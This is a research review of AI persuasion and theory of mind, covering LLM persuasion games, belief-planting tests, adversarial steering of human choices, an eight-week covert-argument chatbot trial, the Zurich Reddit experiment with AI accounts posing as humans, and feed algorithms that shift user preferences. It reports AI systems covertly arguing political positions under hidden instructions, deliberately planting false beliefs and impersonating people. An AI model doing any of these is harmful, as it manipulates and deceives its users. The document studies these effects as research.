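A persuader without a profile of the listener can still work out during the conversation what the listener believes and wants. If influence depends on doing this well, a system that is bad at it should also be a poor persuader. Several experiments have tested this prediction, mostly with games.

### Associative and causal theory of mind

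In the classic test of theory of mind, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and somebody moves it to a box while she is away. The task is to predict where she will look for it. A system with a causal theory of mind represents that Sally wants the marble and believes it is in the basket, and uses both to predict where she will look. A system with an associative theory of mind doesn't need to represent beliefs, because it has learned which cues go with which behaviour, such as that people look for things where they last saw them.

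Both systems answer "the basket", so the question can't distinguish them. A tester could make the story harder by having a friend text Sally about the move, but a system may also have learned that people look where someone last told them to look. Language models could have learned many such associations from text. A causal theory should do better in unfamiliar situations and at choosing what to tell Sally so that she goes to the box.

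In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, a 2024 model, has a causal theory of mind by posing the same problem in two stories. In one, a man chooses between a box of fruit beside him and a basket 50 steps away. In the other, he chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. In both, he should take the easier option unless he believes it offers only what he dislikes. GPT-4o gave fairly human-like answers to each story, but its predictions in the two stories correlated at only 0.48. A perfect correlation is too much to expect, because people might also feel differently about a long wait and a short walk. But when GPT-4o had to infer what the man liked, the correlation was only 0.18.

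*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) traces the internal components that Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, uses to answer questions like the one about Sally. One group of components tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another retrieves the answer. Both groups seem to be general-purpose rather than specific to minds, although the model may also do some computation specific to beliefs.

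### A game in which the persuader has to ask

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, built a game that tests whether a persuader can find out what someone knows and wants, and use that information to persuade them. The players consider three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these facts and has to get the other player, the target, to choose a particular proposal. The target lacks four of them. Two of the missing facts would persuade the target, but the other two would lead the target to choose a third proposal, so a persuader who reveals everything loses.

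In the paper's example, the persuader wants A and the target starts out preferring C. Suppose the target adds a point for every effect it likes and subtracts one for every effect it dislikes, and that it likes safety, speed and trust. With invented starting scores, the game goes like this:

| What the persuader has revealed | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
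| A raises speed, C lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B raises speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that followed these rules exactly. It answered honestly when asked what it knew or liked, but volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. If two proposals tied, it kept its initial preference, so revealing only one of the two helpful facts would have failed here. The persuader could see the bot's values and knowledge on the screen in the "revealed" version, but had to ask about them in the "hidden" version. The values changed from game to game, so no single argument would always work.

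A persuader who named *n* facts at random, with repeats, would win with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then picking both helpful ones. The result is highest, at 7.5%, with six facts.

When the bot's values were hidden, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, won 6% of its games, no better than chance, while people won 29%. When the values were revealed, o3 won 65% and people won 22%. So o3 was good at choosing which facts to reveal once it knew the bot's values, but bad at finding out those values. In hidden games it revealed an average of 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions, while people revealed 2.5 and asked 6.1. In one game it lost, o3 opened by praising A for speeding up development and raising public trust. It didn't ask whether the bot liked those things until its fourth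 message, and the bot disliked both.

People did no better when they could see the bot's values, which suggests that understanding the bot was not their main difficulty. Individual results ranged from winning every game to winning none. Many people may have struggled with the rules or the arithmetic.

### When the target is a person

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot. They received assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, the targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey, and the persuader could try to change those values as well as supply facts. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

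| Target | Values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

With human targets, o3's lead was statistically significant only when values were revealed. But in hidden games, it went from almost always failing to succeeding about half the time while asking fewer questions. In the second experiment, it asked only 0.4 questions per hidden game.

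Moore and colleagues then calculated what the bot would have chosen after each conversation. In the second experiment's hidden games, o3's messages would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. But the people who agreed with o3 weren't necessarily making a mistake. Across that experiment, the targets' choices were never worse for them than the bot's would have been, and 19% of the time they were better. One likely reason is that people may choose between two equally good proposals by picking the one the other player wants, which the bot never does.

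Persuaders could also use tactics that had no effect on the bot. In the third experiment, o3 told one target that a proposal's turbines would raise local biodiversity by at least 20%, although the game specified only whether each effect was an increase or a decrease.

### Can persuasion and mental modelling come apart?

The paper concludes that o3 persuades people without planning around their mental states. The claim that o3 can't do such planning is the weaker part of this conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the first study with this game, tested an older model, o1-preview, which won about 20% of hidden games. That rose to 60% when the model first saw an example of a winning game, and to 80% when the rules made it choose on every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact. These variants had only 20 games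 each, but they suggest that o1-preview could use knowledge of the bot's values and mostly failed to ask for it. The researchers reasonably reply that knowing what to ask is part of theory of mind, but failing to ask is different from being unable to use the answer.

The game also requires memory and planning. A persuader has to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information. Memory is probably not o3's main problem, since it did well when all of that information was on the screen, but planning over several turns might be. Unlike people in the ordinary conversations that language models learn from, the bot doesn't volunteer what it cares about, so o3 may have depended on hints that it never got.

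The human persuaders' results are better evidence than o3's because people can win the hidden game against the bot, at least sometimes, so the argument doesn't depend on what o3 lacks. With human targets, they asked 1.6 questions per hidden game, compared with 6.1 with the bot, and what they revealed would have won over the bot only 2% of the time. Yet they persuaded 34% of the human targets. So even persuaders who can plan around someone's beliefs and values may not do so when the listener is a cooperative person. The argument's weak point is that 34% is about what one would expect if the targets had chosen again at random among three proposals, and the 7.5% baseline applies only to the bot.

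Another problem is that the second and third experiments excluded more than half of their games. The second kept 184 of 413, and the third kept 146 of 422. In most of the excluded games, the target's first choice, made before any messages, didn't fit the target's values. In the third experiment, this rule removed 78% of o3's completed games with revealed values, compared with 52% of the human persuaders'. The 94% in the table is therefore 17 of 18 games.

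With the excluded games included, o3 still beat human persuaders when values were revealed. But the odds ratio for o3's apparent benefit from seeing a target's own values fell from about 22 to about 1.8, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. The jump from 43% to 94% is therefore poor evidence that personal information makes an AI much more persuasive.

### Newer models

Models have improved a lot since o3. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, on planting beliefs through actions rather than words. For example, a model might give someone a false belief about where the coffee machine is by bringing them into the kitchen to see it, sending them out and then moving it. The researchers also turned each task into ordinary questions about who believed what in a finished story. The table shows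 the share of the 440 false-belief tasks that each of the four strongest models passed in each form.

| Model | Answering questions | Planting the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

GPT-5 had the lowest score for answering questions but by far the highest for planting beliefs, and it was the only model that did better than the 40 human participants. Even on the tasks where it got a question wrong, it planted the beliefs 73% of the time. A developer who relied on question-and-answer tests would have ranked these models in almost the reverse order of their ability to plant beliefs.

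GPT-5 may still have used shortcuts, and its success varied more between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding, than people's did. The characters also went wherever the model sent them and had no desires for it to discover. So the study doesn't show whether newer models would overcome o3's failure to ask questions. Running the strongest current models against the original bot would be an easy way to find out.

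### Steering people with an imitation of their choices

A system can also steer people using a model that nobody designed to represent beliefs or desires. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a small neural network to imitate people by predicting each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first network's choices. The adversary could train against the first network hundreds of thousands of times, which would have been impractical with people. Finally, the researchers used the adversary on real people in three tasks.

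In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times and sometimes won a cent. The adversary set when each square would pay, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The adversary achieved this mainly by assigning the other square's rewards to turns when the person was unlikely to choose it, so people never saw most of those rewards.

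In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another, which appeared on 10% of 350 turns. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. Its order led to an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for a random order. In this task the adversary did not see the person's responses, so it relied on a response model alone.

The third experiment was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send some to the adversary. The amount tripled on the way, and the adversary chose how much to return. One version of the adversary was trained to earn as much as possible. It made generous repayments early on, cut them sharply once people trusted it and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 participants than a program that made random repayments did. A second version,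 trained to equalise earnings, played with another 155 people and significantly narrowed the earnings gap between the two players.

In the first and third tasks, the imitating network followed each person's choices as they played, so it was a model of that person, though it lasted only minutes. Its internal units, at most ten, might have tracked something like an expectation of reward, but nobody had to identify this as a belief for the adversary to work.

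The adversary did need to train on a model that resembled people. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. Against the network that imitated people, this adversary drew 58% of choices to the target, while the adversary trained on that network drew 76%.

### A hand-written rule does as well

Later work on almost the same two-choice task suggests that a fitted model isn't always necessary. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to bias people's choices as strongly as possible, again with 25 rewards for each option. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the entry that produced the largest bias in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They wrote it by hand, on the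 assumption that people like regular patterns. It rewarded every second choice of the target at first, then every third, and so on. If the player chose the other option, the pattern paused until they returned to the target.

The rule drew 69.8% of choices to the target, almost the same share as the trained adversary, although the two never competed directly. The 262 people who played against it earned no more than they would have by choosing at random. Players who divided their choices more evenly earned more, because they found rewards that the others missed.

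The competition's organisers drew a different lesson. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* describes the competition as a test of mathematical models of choice against psychological principles, and Loewenstein, in *Towards Choice Engineering*, reports that the mathematical models were the most effective. The accounts may differ because they refer to different tracks of the competition. One track allowed only schedules fixed in advance, while the other let an algorithm react to each player. The hand-written rule, which reacted to players, beat the best fixed schedule by about five percentage points.

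Psychologists put one general fact about people into the rule's few lines of code, so its success doesn't mean that steering people requires no knowledge of them. That fact was enough for a narrow goal in a setting where the algorithm controlled every reward, which fits the theorems suggesting that narrow goals require little modelling.

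## Field trials of chatbots and phone prompts over weeks

In most of the persuasion experiments described so far, researchers paid people to discuss an assigned topic and measured their views minutes later. In a field trial, people use a system in their daily lives and can talk to it about something else, ignore its notifications or stop using it. Researchers measure the outcome days or weeks later. The result therefore depends both on how often an attempt at influence reaches people and on how much it changes them when it does.

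### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's politics without their noticing. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant with web search and voice, running on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to the assistant through tasks such as planning trips. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks, and paid them for each week they had at least ten conversations.

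For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everybody. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. The other two groups used the same assistant without this instruction. At the end, the 632 people in one of those groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in an ordinary survey experiment.

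Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The covert effect is hard to distinguish from zero. It passed the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025), but its 95% confidence interval just includes zero, and no effect appeared in seven weekly surveys during the trial.

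After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic of basic income, so the researchers gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested economic topics on the home screen, which nearly doubled the share to 60%. People in the covert group averaged about 65 conversations over the eight weeks, and the assistant mentioned basic income in about two of them.

### Too few chances to argue

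The covert assistant doesn't seem to have failed for lack of information about its users. It had information on which side each person was on, and people who already used another AI could provide a document from it describing their preferences and past conversations. But users seldom gave the assistant a reason to discuss policy. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. When the assistant did mention basic income, the sentences naming it typically totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

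The rarity of these conversations explains only part of the result. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued the intended side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction worked only through those conversations, its effect on the people who had them was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The researchers also used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would provide. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but the assistant did not persuade them any more than it persuaded the other group. A passing remark may be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

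Timing probably exaggerates the gap between the two methods. The researchers measured views straight after the open conversation, whereas the last covert remark might have been weeks earlier. They cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 effect would have lasted. The effect faded in an earlier test on the same platform, in which the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction either to defend social media or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, so a hidden instruction can evidently change views when the topic is certain to come up. That effect fell to 0.10 three weeks later and to 0.03, no longer statistically significant, by the end of the main trial.

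The main trial covered a single issue, on which few Americans hold firm views, and Velez and colleagues instructed the assistant to be subtle. A company could train a model to persuade, or have it argue more often and more forcefully, but users might notice. Even with the subtle version, people rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they didn't send significantly fewer messages during the trial. Unlike the owner of a feed, the assistant also couldn't control which news or posts people saw. The trial suggests that opportunity was the likeliest limit on the assistant's influence, but it didn't vary what the assistant knew about its users, so it couldn't measure what more knowledge would have added.

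### Five days of personalised advice

A trial by Google DeepMind did vary what the chatbot knew. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026) reports on 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The chatbot started afresh each day for one group and received summaries of the person's earlier conversations for a second. For a third, it had a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality and hobbies.

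Participants rated the chatbot with memory 0.67 standard deviations more personalised than the basic one, and the chatbot with a profile 0.79 more. But personalisation did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or find it more useful or competent. Those ratings rose at similar rates in all three groups, by 0.12 to 0.19 standard deviations per session. The paper attributes the rise to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it directly, because every group had the same number of sessions and the analysis left out people who dropped out.

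Personalisation did affect a few outcomes:

- **Following advice.** After the first conversation, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with a profile. By the fifth day, the profile group had closed roughly half of the gap.
- **Disclosing personal details.** The number of personal details people revealed grew faster with memory than in the basic group, but they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate.
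- **Asking other people.** After the trial, the profile group was more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the basic group was, by 0.29 standard deviations. The paper reports that comfort with human advisers fell in the other two groups.
- **Views on AI advice.** Both personalised groups were less likely than the basic group to agree that it is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots.

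Only the result about experts comes from the main outcomes the researchers registered in advance. The early reluctance to follow advice is also unlikely to be chance, but it may have little to do with personal information. On the first day, the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet. It had only an instruction to personalise its replies, which the basic chatbot lacked, and that instruction may have put people off. The headset study had the same flaw.

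The researchers chose each day's topic, and the chatbot wasn't meant to change any particular belief. The trial therefore gives only indirect evidence about persuasion, through people's trust in the chatbot and what they tell it.

### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on people who, unlike the participants in both trials above, didn't know they were in a study. The researchers used AI accounts that posed as human on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. They told the moderators only after the experiment ended. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

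*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the accounts used three kinds of comment. Some were generic, and others drew on a language model's guesses, based on the other person's past posts, about their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas, which is close to a response model. Comparing the three could have tested whether a profile of the individual persuades better than general knowledge of what works on the forum.

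Nobody outside the team can make that comparison, because the preprint is no longer public and the released archive of 1,532 comments doesn't identify which kind each one was. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the tactics in the archived comments. They found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience, such as being a lawyer, an immigrant or the survivor of a trauma. About 46% referred to the other person's identity or to a social group, and 75% cited outside sources.

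The accounts reportedly received between 6 and 12 deltas each, so some users said the comments had changed their minds. Human commenters might have earned as many deltas in the same threads, so this doesn't establish that the AI was more persuasive than they were. The accounts also used false identities, and people may have believed an argument because they thought it came from a trauma counsellor.

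The lack of consent also limited what the experiment could measure. The researchers couldn't survey users before and after an argument without revealing the study, ask them weeks later whether they still held their new view, or be sure they were people rather than other bots. Repeating the experiment to fill these gaps would be unethical.

### Prompts to walk

Behaviour is easier to track over weeks than belief, because a watch can count steps without the wearer having to answer questions. Health researchers use such tracking to test "just-in-time adaptive interventions", which use sensors to choose moments when a person may need support or be open to it. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of one, HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks.

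The first HeartSteps trial lasted 42 days, and the app had up to five chances a day to send a suggestion. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* explains that the app used sensor data to rule out unsuitable moments, such as when the person was already walking. *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2025) reports that the app sent a suggestion with a probability of 0.6 at each remaining moment, and that a wristband counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes.

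This design is called a micro-randomised trial. An ordinary trial assigns each person to a group once, but this one randomises the same person again at every decision point, perhaps 200 times. Suppose in the first week a man averages 300 steps in the half-hour after a suggestion, and 240 after a moment when the app could have sent one but didn't. In the sixth week the averages are 250 and 240. Chance decided which moments received a suggestion, so the best estimate is that the effect has fallen from 60 steps to 10. But the method measures only the immediate effect. If a suggestion leads the man to take his five o'clock walk at three instead, those steps count towards the effect even though his daily total doesn't change.

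Later versions of HeartSteps used a bandit algorithm to set the probability of sending each suggestion. The bandit uses information including the time of day, the weather and the person's recent activity (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*). The trials of versions 2, 3 and 4 had 59, 60 and 79 participants and lasted six, nine and twelve months, respectively. Good moments to send a suggestion can also differ between groups. Heart patients in Seattle walked most around midday, while overweight adults in Southern California, whose trial began during the pandemic, walked most in the early morning and late afternoon.

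*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) warns that people who receive too many prompts to walk may get used to them or stop using the app. In a similar trial with 108 heart patients, the clearest effects came in the first month. Atluri, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* that a text during that month raised steps over the next hour by 17% for people with a Fitbit. For those with an Apple Watch, the increase was 10% and narrowly missed statistical significance. After the first month, the results differed between the two devices.

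The HeartSteps team has since changed its aim to improving how people feel about exercise. Gazi and colleagues cite evidence that whether people keep exercising depends more on these feelings than on short bursts of activity. The next version will try to improve them by, for instance, pairing suggestions with something pleasant. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes the trial of its new algorithm as still to come.

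### Do personalised prompts beat simple ones?

Prompts can work even if personalising them adds nothing, so researchers also need to compare ways of choosing prompts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a re-analysis of the first HeartSteps trial that estimated the results of three policies. Sending suggestions only when people were at home or work produced about 55 more steps per half-hour than never sending any, a gain of 22%. Sending them whenever people were available gave an estimated step count about 3% lower than sending them only at home or work. With just 44 participants, neither difference was statistically significant, but most of the apparent gain came from sending suggestions at all rather than from using the person's location.

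Atluri and colleagues found no consistent benefit from two simple kinds of tailoring, even in a six-month trial with 70,552 random choices. Including the person's name in a text made no significant difference, and neither did the time of day it was written for.

Trials of bandits have had better results. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, studied 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. Daily steps rose by 19% among people whose texts a bandit chose, compared with 1.6% among people who received random texts and 3.9% in a control group that received only a weekly question about mood. The bandit also sent more texts, skipping the daily motivational message 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the random system. The extra texts are unlikely to explain the whole difference,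 since the random group did no better than the control group, but each group had only 50 to 65 people.

A much larger trial found a smaller benefit. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Lee, Hegde and colleagues randomised 13,463 American Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days in 2024. One group received no prompts from the study. The other three received one a day, in the morning or afternoon, on one of six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise. For one group, the system picked the theme and time at random. For another, it followed a fixed rule based on a questionnaire about each person's barriers to exercise and preferred time. For the last group, a bandit algorithm used the questionnaire, the person's age, weight and step history, and everyone's responses so far. The table shows how much more daily steps increased in each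 prompted group than in the group that received no prompts.

| How the system chose prompts | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +78 | +63 |
| By a fixed rule based on the questionnaire | +58 | +75 |
| With a bandit | +296 | +210 |

Only the bandit's gains were statistically significant. In the first month it also clearly beat both other methods. By the second month, the main test, its lead had shrunk to 147 steps over random prompts and 135 over the fixed rule, and neither was statistically significant. The analysis included only the 57% of participants who met the entry criteria and had enough step data.

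Steps rose by 390 a day in the first month even in the comparison group, which received no prompts, perhaps because of the season or because people who join an exercise study already want to walk more. Without that group, a before-and-after comparison would have counted this increase as an effect of the prompts. The same caution applies to a pilot study of lifestyle plans for depression. *Treating the Person, Not the Population* (2026), a post by two of the study's researchers, reports that personalised plans "nearly doubled standard remission rates". Comparing volunteers with standard rates can't separate the effect of the plans from other differences between the volunteers and typical patients.

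In the Fitbit trial, the fixed rule used each person's questionnaire answers to choose prompts, but its choices were no better than chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that people's barriers change from day to day. The rule also relied on the untested assumption that people respond best to prompts about their biggest barriers. The bandit could learn from what people did after each prompt.

Even the bandit's success may have depended little on its information about individuals. It learned from everyone's data together, and it sent 10% more prompts about people's ability to exercise than the random system did, and 7% more prompts in the afternoon. If those choices worked better for most people, a response model could have produced much of the gain. Random prompts are also easy to beat, because they include the least effective themes as often as the best ones. A fifth group that always received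 the theme and time that worked best on average would have shown how much of the bandit's advantage came from treating people differently.

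## Evidence from feeds and advertising

The covert chatbot in the eight-week trial rarely had a chance to argue, whereas a social media feed has many chances to influence its users because it selects most of what they see on the platform and records how they react. Feeds and advertising systems therefore offer a large-scale test of whether modelling people helps to change them, although the companies mostly measure clicks and viewing time rather than beliefs.

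### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a feed, software gathers candidate posts, often several hundred. For each one, a model predicts how likely this person is to take various actions. X (2026) lists 15 predicted actions for its "For You" feed, including liking, replying, watching a video, following the author and blocking the author. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

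score = Σ weight × P(action)

Actions such as blocking and reporting have negative weights, so a post that is likely to provoke them moves down.

A feed's ranking depends as much on the weights the company gives to different actions as on the model's predictions of what the user will do. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes weights that Twitter released in 2023, under which a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. For a provocative opinion, the chances are 5% and 3%. The photo scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37, and the opinion scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.84. The opinion ranks higher even though the user's chance of liking the photo is four times as high. Platforms often change these weights,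 according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*.

### Models of a user's history

The predictions come increasingly from large sequence models, which work much like language models but read a list of a person's past actions instead of text. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes one that ranks most of LinkedIn's feed. Its input is up to 1,000 posts the member has seen in the past year, each followed by what the member did. Only a tenth of the posts that got no click are kept, so the list covers a longer period. The model learns to predict the member's action on each post in the list, and LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily with new data.

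In live tests against LinkedIn's previous model, the new one increased time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. It also needed about 80% fewer hand-designed inputs, because it learned most of what they contained from the raw history. But it still needed data on how popular each post was with everyone else, which belongs in a response model rather than a person model. For members with fewer than ten recorded actions, adding a profile summary noticeably improved the predictions.

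Advertising systems use even longer histories. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a model that processes thousands of a user's clicks, views and purchases in advance and stores the result as an embedding. A faster model then combines the embedding with recent activity and each candidate advertisement. Predictions kept improving with more computing power and longer histories, and using several types of action worked better than using one. Together with other changes to Meta's models, this approach increased conversions (such as purchases) by 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook.

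Chinese platforms report gains of a similar size. *TGR* (2026) describes a test on a Tencent service in which a new sequence model raised the click rate by 3.57% and watch time by 1.29%. On the short-video app Kuaishou Lite, the ranking model in *UniFormer* (2026) raised watch time by 1.1%, but time in the app by only 0.26%. Some of the extra viewing may therefore have replaced other activity in the app.

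These tests compare a new model with an already good one, so they don't measure what the whole system adds. An improvement of a few per cent is still worth a lot to a company with a billion users. None of the tests measured whether users' beliefs changed.

The embeddings model each person in detail, but only what that person is likely to do on the platform. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. A system with only those clicks will make the same prediction for both about an article on national politics, and it will probably be wrong about Bob. More data might separate them, for example if Bob also clicks on his friends' holiday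 photos. The system would then predict Bob's clicks better, but it still wouldn't represent friendship as his reason for clicking.

### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a system like this could change people without understanding them. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible*, quoted in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*, he says feed algorithms are not "particularly intelligent", but that the way for them to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He says people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so an algorithm could get more clicks by making its users more extreme.

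The algorithm would only have to learn which sequences of items lead to more clicks, which it could do without any concept of a person. Suppose a man clicks on 10% of moderate articles and 5% of partisan ones, but would click on 30% of partisan articles once he had seen 20 of them. Out of 100 articles, he would click on an average of 10 if all were moderate and 25 if all were partisan (1 of the first 20 and 24 of the other 80). An algorithm that chooses each article only to maximise the chance of an immediate click will keep showing him moderate ones. One that also credits an article with later clicks could discover the partisan sequence by trial and error on many users.

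The platform gains in this example from the higher click rate, not from predictability itself, because a user who predictably clicks on nothing is of no use to it. Russell's argument therefore depends on two facts about people: the feed can change their tastes, and the changed tastes produce more clicks.

It also seems to require an algorithm that plans beyond the next click, whereas the rankers at LinkedIn and X predict immediate reactions. But Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that training an algorithm only on immediate results is not a reliable safeguard. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for an algorithm changing the data it will later receive, for instance by changing its users' interests or driving some users away.

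In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately but earned it a full point on the next turn. Training rewarded only the current turn, so the program should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. These programs often learned to cooperate, because those that happened to cooperate scored better over time and were copied. On a simulated news site, the same selection process made recommenders accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests more.

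A platform does something similar when it tries several rankers for a few weeks and keeps the one that gets the most engagement. It could end up with a ranker that changes its users, even though nobody designed the ranker to plan ahead.

Russell co-wrote a study of how to detect such changes before a system goes live. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on simulated users' past choices to forecast how a new recommender would change their preferences, then compared the forecast with how preferences would change under random recommendations. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point, and one trained for short-term engagement did so less strongly. Adding a penalty for unwanted changes reduced these shifts.

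Kasirzadeh and Evans used causal diagrams to describe what they call "user tampering", in which a recommendation changes a person's opinions in a way that later earns the system more reward. In their simulation, a Q-learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, which made later recommendations that matched the new views succeed more often.

All of this work used simulated users, whose interests the researchers had programmed to change. The simulations show that standard algorithms can find and exploit changeable interests where they exist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much real recommenders manipulate users in this way.

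### Switching the algorithm on and off

Experiments on real platforms test one part of the argument, whether a feed can change people at all. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. It also cites studies of YouTube's algorithm that found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see mainly what they already agree with. However, audits that only record recommendations can't measure their effect on viewers.

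Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might not reveal its effects, because they could persist afterwards. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and similar people who didn't.

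| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

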